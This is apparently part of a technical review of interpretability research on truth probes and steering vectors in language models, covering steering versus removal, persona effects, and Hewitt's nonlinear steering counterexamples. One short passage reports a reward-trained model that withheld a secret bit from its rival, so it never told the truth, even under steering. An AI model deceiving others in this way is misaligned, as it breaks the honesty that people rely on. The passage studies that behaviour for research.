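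Any large enough disturbance can change a network's output, so interventions need controls. *Steering the Language Axis* adds random vectors of the same length as the steering vector. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* compares steering's effect on the probability of correct words with its effect on the probability of random words.

Steering and removal can give opposite results on the same model. Suppose a model stores truth twice, along two perpendicular directions, and outputs TRUE when the two scores add up to more than 0.5.

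| Statement and intervention | First copy | Second copy | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, none | 1 | 1 | 2 | TRUE |
| True, first copy removed | 0 | 1 | 1 | TRUE |
| True, both copies removed | 0 | 0 | 0 | FALSE |
| False, none | 0 | 0 | 0 | FALSE |
| False, first copy added | 1 | 0 | 1 | TRUE |

Steering tests whether a change along a direction is enough to change the output, and removal tests whether the model needs that direction. The two tests can give different results. If a network holds two copies of the same information, adding the first copy can change the answer even though removing it has no effect.

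### Turning false statements into true ones

Marks and Tegmark ran a steering experiment on the LLaMA-2 models. Their prompt contained two labelled statements about Spanish words, such as "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'", followed by a new statement for the model to label TRUE or FALSE. They fitted vectors to other datasets, such as *cities*, then added them to the activations at the end of each false statement and subtracted them for true statements. They scaled each vector so that adding it to the average false activation in its training data gave the same probe score as the average true activation.

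They measured the result with the *normalised indirect effect* (NIE). Let PD be the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE). When the vector is added to false statements,

NIE = (PD of steered false statements − PD of false statements) / (PD of true statements − PD of false statements)

An NIE of 0 means that the vector had no effect. An NIE of 1 means that the model labeled the steered false statements true as confidently as it labels true ones. Suppose PD is −0.6 for false statements, 0.8 for true ones and 0.59 for steered false ones. The NIE is (0.59 + 0.6)/(0.8 + 0.6) = 1.19/1.4 = 0.85. The formula for true statements swaps the roles of true and false.

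| Training data | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Cities* and *neg_cities* | Difference in means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| | Contrast-consistent search | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| "Larger than" | Difference in means | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
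| | Logistic regression | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Difference in means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference in means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |

In the 13B model, difference in means had a much larger effect than logistic regression, although the two classified the Spanish statements about equally well. Adding "smaller than" statements to the "larger than" ones in the training data made the probes more accurate on Spanish words but reduced the effect of difference in means from 0.71 to 0.26.

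The rule for choosing the length may explain part of the advantage of difference in means. If Δ = μ⁺ − μ⁻ is the difference in means and w is some other readout vector, the rule gives

(w·Δ / w·w) w

This is the component of Δ along w, so it is shorter than Δ unless the two are parallel. In the two-property example, Δ = (1, 0), while the readout vector (1, −0.75) becomes (0.64, −0.48). A later layer that reads truth with (1, 0) would therefore receive only 64% of the full change. Adding Δ gives every linear readout the full change from the average false activation to the average true one. This is guaranteed only for the training data, so the effect that a vector fitted to cities has on Spanish words is evidence that the network uses the direction, and that going from false to true changes the activation in a similar direction for different topics.

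However, in the 13B model, a difference-in-means probe fitted to passages with likely and unlikely endings had effects of 0.70 and 0.54, even though the passages made no factual claims and the probe classified some datasets worse than chance. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this may be because the true Spanish statements used for the test are also the more probable text. They didn't test this explanation by repeating the experiment on the negated translations, where the true statements are the less probable text. Some of the effect of the "truth" vectors could therefore also come from making statements seem more probable.

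### The best readout and the best steering vector

A fairer comparison would control for how strongly each vector disturbs the model. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?*, do this by measuring how much each vector changes the model's next-word predictions after neutral sentences from Wikipedia. They then compare all vectors at the lengths that produce the same small change. Their vectors form a continuous series, from the strongly corrected difference in means (small λ) to the plain one (very large λ):

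(Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻)

One study tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 8 to 12 billion parameters on truthfulness, using true and false answers to TruthfulQA questions, and on the sentiment of reviews. At the layer chosen in advance, the best readout was never the best steering vector, because steering worked best with directions closer to the difference in means. The pattern held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept when the study tested ten layers.

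The plain difference in means wasn't always best. For sentiment, a vector between the two extremes had a 27–56% stronger effect, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when reading and steering used matching texts.

These results fit the distinction between a readout vector and a displacement. They also mean that if a researcher adds a probe's weight vector to an activation and sees little change, the researcher learns little about whether the model uses the property.

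### Several directions that change the answer

In their 2025 work on truth cones, Yu and colleagues searched directly for vectors that influence a model's answers. They told Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 models to answer "Yes" or "No" to statements about cities, chemical symbols and animals, and used gradient descent to find vectors that met three conditions. Adding the vector to the model's activations on a false statement had to produce "Yes", removing it from the activations on a true statement had to produce "No", and removing it had to leave replies to unrelated instructions nearly unchanged. They removed each vector at every layer and token.

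For cones with one to five perpendicular vectors, they drew random combinations with non-negative weights and measured how often removal turned a correct answer into a wrong one:

| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 100% | 98.6% | 91.2% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98.6% | 45.1% | 67.2% | 78.9% | 65.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.6% | 97.3% |
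| Gemma-2-2B | 100% | 100% | 53.7% | 43.1% | 27.1% |

The side effects on unrelated instructions were small. In Gemma-2-9B, the difference in means had a cosine of 0.12 to 0.23 with the first vector of each cone and below 0.00000001 in size with the others. Yu and colleagues conclude from this that the difference in means captures only one part of how these models represent truth. But cosines that small are far below what even random directions would give, so they almost certainly come from the way the search constructed the vectors and aren't evidence about truth.

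A more serious problem is that the vectors may control agreement instead of truth. The test removes them from true statements, for which the wrong answer is always "No". A vector whose removal made the model answer "No" to every statement would score 100%, and the check on summaries, rewriting and similar tasks would probably not reveal it. Asking "Is this statement false?" would distinguish between the two explanations, because the correct answer to a true statement would then be "No".

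The cones are therefore evidence that several directions can control a yes-or-no verdict, but they don't establish how many dimensions a model uses to represent truth.

### Answering as a scholar of 1500

Researchers changed models' answers by manipulating each of the vectors described so far. However, evidence from November 2026 suggests that models' answers sometimes don't depend on such a vector when no one manipulates it. In *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, Ghosh (2026) told models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo families to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. Without this persona, the models said that 3–6% of the falsehoods believed at that time were true. With it, they said that 41–89% were true, and the scores from truth probes also moved towards "true".

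Removing the truth directions reduced the persona's effect on the answers by only 0–13%. With a 13% reduction, a model that went from calling 5% of the falsehoods true to calling 65% true would still call 57% true. If the persona changed the answers by changing the truth score, removing the directions should have undone most of the effect.

Ghosh also examined a truth probe at the position where the model produces its answer. The probe's scores correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94, but its direction accounted for only 1–18% of the persona's effect. The rest must have come from something else in the activations at that position. The results were similar when the models wrote full sentences and in tests with LoRA, a method that fine-tunes a model by training a small number of added parameters.

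In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, another study of historical characters, fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on answers in character made it play its roles convincingly. But the fine-tuning raised the truth scores of falsehoods the characters believed by only 0.05, on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. In Ghosh's experiment, by contrast, the scores changed but had little influence on the answers. In both cases, the truth scores fail to explain the model's answers.

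A persona's effect on a probe also depends on which token's activation researchers read. Von Klinski and colleagues tested a truth probe on models playing characters who deny basic facts. Its AUROC was 0.628 at the last token of the statement and 0.900 at the marker that ends the speaker's turn.

Ghosh's removal may have missed other copies of the same information, as in the example with two copies. This is plausible for truth, since *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* found five perpendicular directions that each separated true from false statements. The model might also store the information in a form that linear probes can't find. Ghosh is less certain about the mechanism than about the effect and notes that the results cover only linear probes.

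The experiment is still good evidence that the persona's influence doesn't depend much on the directions Ghosh removed. It doesn't show whether the models use those directions to judge a statement without a persona. It also has no bearing on linear separability or linear accessibility, which require only that the directions can be read.

### When steering fails

Steering can fail even when the readout is perfect. In the game with a secret bit, Jayabahu had a probe with an AUROC of 1.000 for the true bit. Jayabahu added the probe's direction to the activations of a model trained through rewards, at strengths of up to 8.6% of the activations' typical length. The model never told its rival the truth in 1,000 trials at each strength, which puts the rate of truth-telling at each strength below 0.3% with 95% confidence. But the model never told its rival the truth without steering either, so the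 test could detect only an increase, and stronger steering might have produced one.

Steering along directions for the correctness of a model's own answers has also worked poorly. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tried seven ways of obtaining a steering vector or a trained equivalent, including probe weights and the difference in means. None consistently improved answers to new questions. One trained version increased its reward during training but did no better than a random direction on 12 new tasks, though such a small test could easily miss a modest effect. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports that steering similarly failed to correct errors by medical language models.

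*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that a direction for refusal changed how often models began a reply with a refusal, but a direction for correctness had no comparable effect. The paper suggests this is because a model can always begin with a refusal, whereas a correct answer requires a specific fact, which a single vector can't supply for every question. A second refusal probe, fitted to activations from before a rescaling step, was just as accurate but had half the effect on the output, so a failure to change the output may also depend on where researchers intervene.

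Steering is easier when the model judges a statement in the prompt, because the model only has to choose between two verdicts. The failures with correctness therefore don't contradict Marks and Tegmark's result.

*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) had more success with correctness. In six models, steering along a fitted direction had effects of 2.8 to 10.0 percentage points on 617 held-out TruthfulQA questions, which was 4.1 to 9.6 points more than steering along a perpendicular direction. The study also erased the direction and concluded that the models needed it. To estimate how many dimensions were involved, it used *distributed alignment search*, which learns a subspace and patches only the part of the activation inside it. The effect was strongest with one to five dimensions, and four of the five models tested did worse with 32. The study bases its claim about the number of dimensions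 on this search alone, because steering along one direction or erasing it can't show how many others matter.

A failed attempt to steer the model counts as evidence against the network using the direction only if the vector, its length and the location were suitable, and the model could produce the desired output. If w·h(x) correctly classifies new statements, the property is linearly readable on them, even if adding w to the activation doesn't steer the model.

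### One vector, four tasks

Successful steering can be misleading too. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) used gradient descent to find a single vector that, at each of four lengths, steers a language model towards a different task and not the other three. One of the tasks is to write a response with negative sentiment. Hewitt also found two vectors that each steer towards a different task but, when added together, steer towards an unrelated third one.

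Simple nonlinear layers can behave like this. Suppose s is the score along the added vector. The expression

ReLU(s − 1) − 2·ReLU(s − 2) + ReLU(s − 3)

is 1 at s = 2 and 0 whenever s is below 1 or above 3. A layer that computes it responds to a vector of length 2 but not to one of length 4, and other neurons could respond only at length 4, 6 or 8. Likewise, ReLU(s₁ + s₂ − 1) stays at 0 when either of two scores is 1 and the other is 0, but responds when both are 1.

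Hewitt presents the results as violations of Olah's two conditions, that a property's intensity scales its vector and that the vectors of several properties add up. One objection is that the search optimised the vectors for this behaviour. It could adjust thousands of numbers, so it may have found activations that no ordinary text produces, and the vectors need not correspond to anything the model represents. Hewitt replies that there is no good reason to consider a difference in means more natural than an optimised vector, since an average of activations is also odd and optimised vectors steer better. Hewitt argues that anyone who relies on naturalness should define it in a way that excludes the counterexamples.

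Asking for a definition is reasonable, but a vector isn't more natural because it steers the model better. Olah's conditions describe the activations a model produces from its input. Researchers can test them without steering, for instance by comparing how activations change between false and true statements across topics. Hewitt's experiments test how later layers respond to vectors researchers add. Those layers are nonlinear, so they can respond in complicated ways even to activations that are exact sums of one vector per property.

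The experiments undermine a common inference from steering. A vector that produces some behaviour at one length may not produce more of it at twice the length, and may not represent that behaviour. Yu and colleagues require a truth vector's effect to increase steadily with the vector's length, and Hewitt's vector shows why researchers have to check this.

Adding αv to h changes a linear readout's score from w·h to w·h + α(w·v). The score therefore changes linearly with α, even while the model's behaviour switches from one task to another. Hewitt accepts that linear probes work well and that some directions may be truly linear, but objects to assuming that a given property is linear without testing it.
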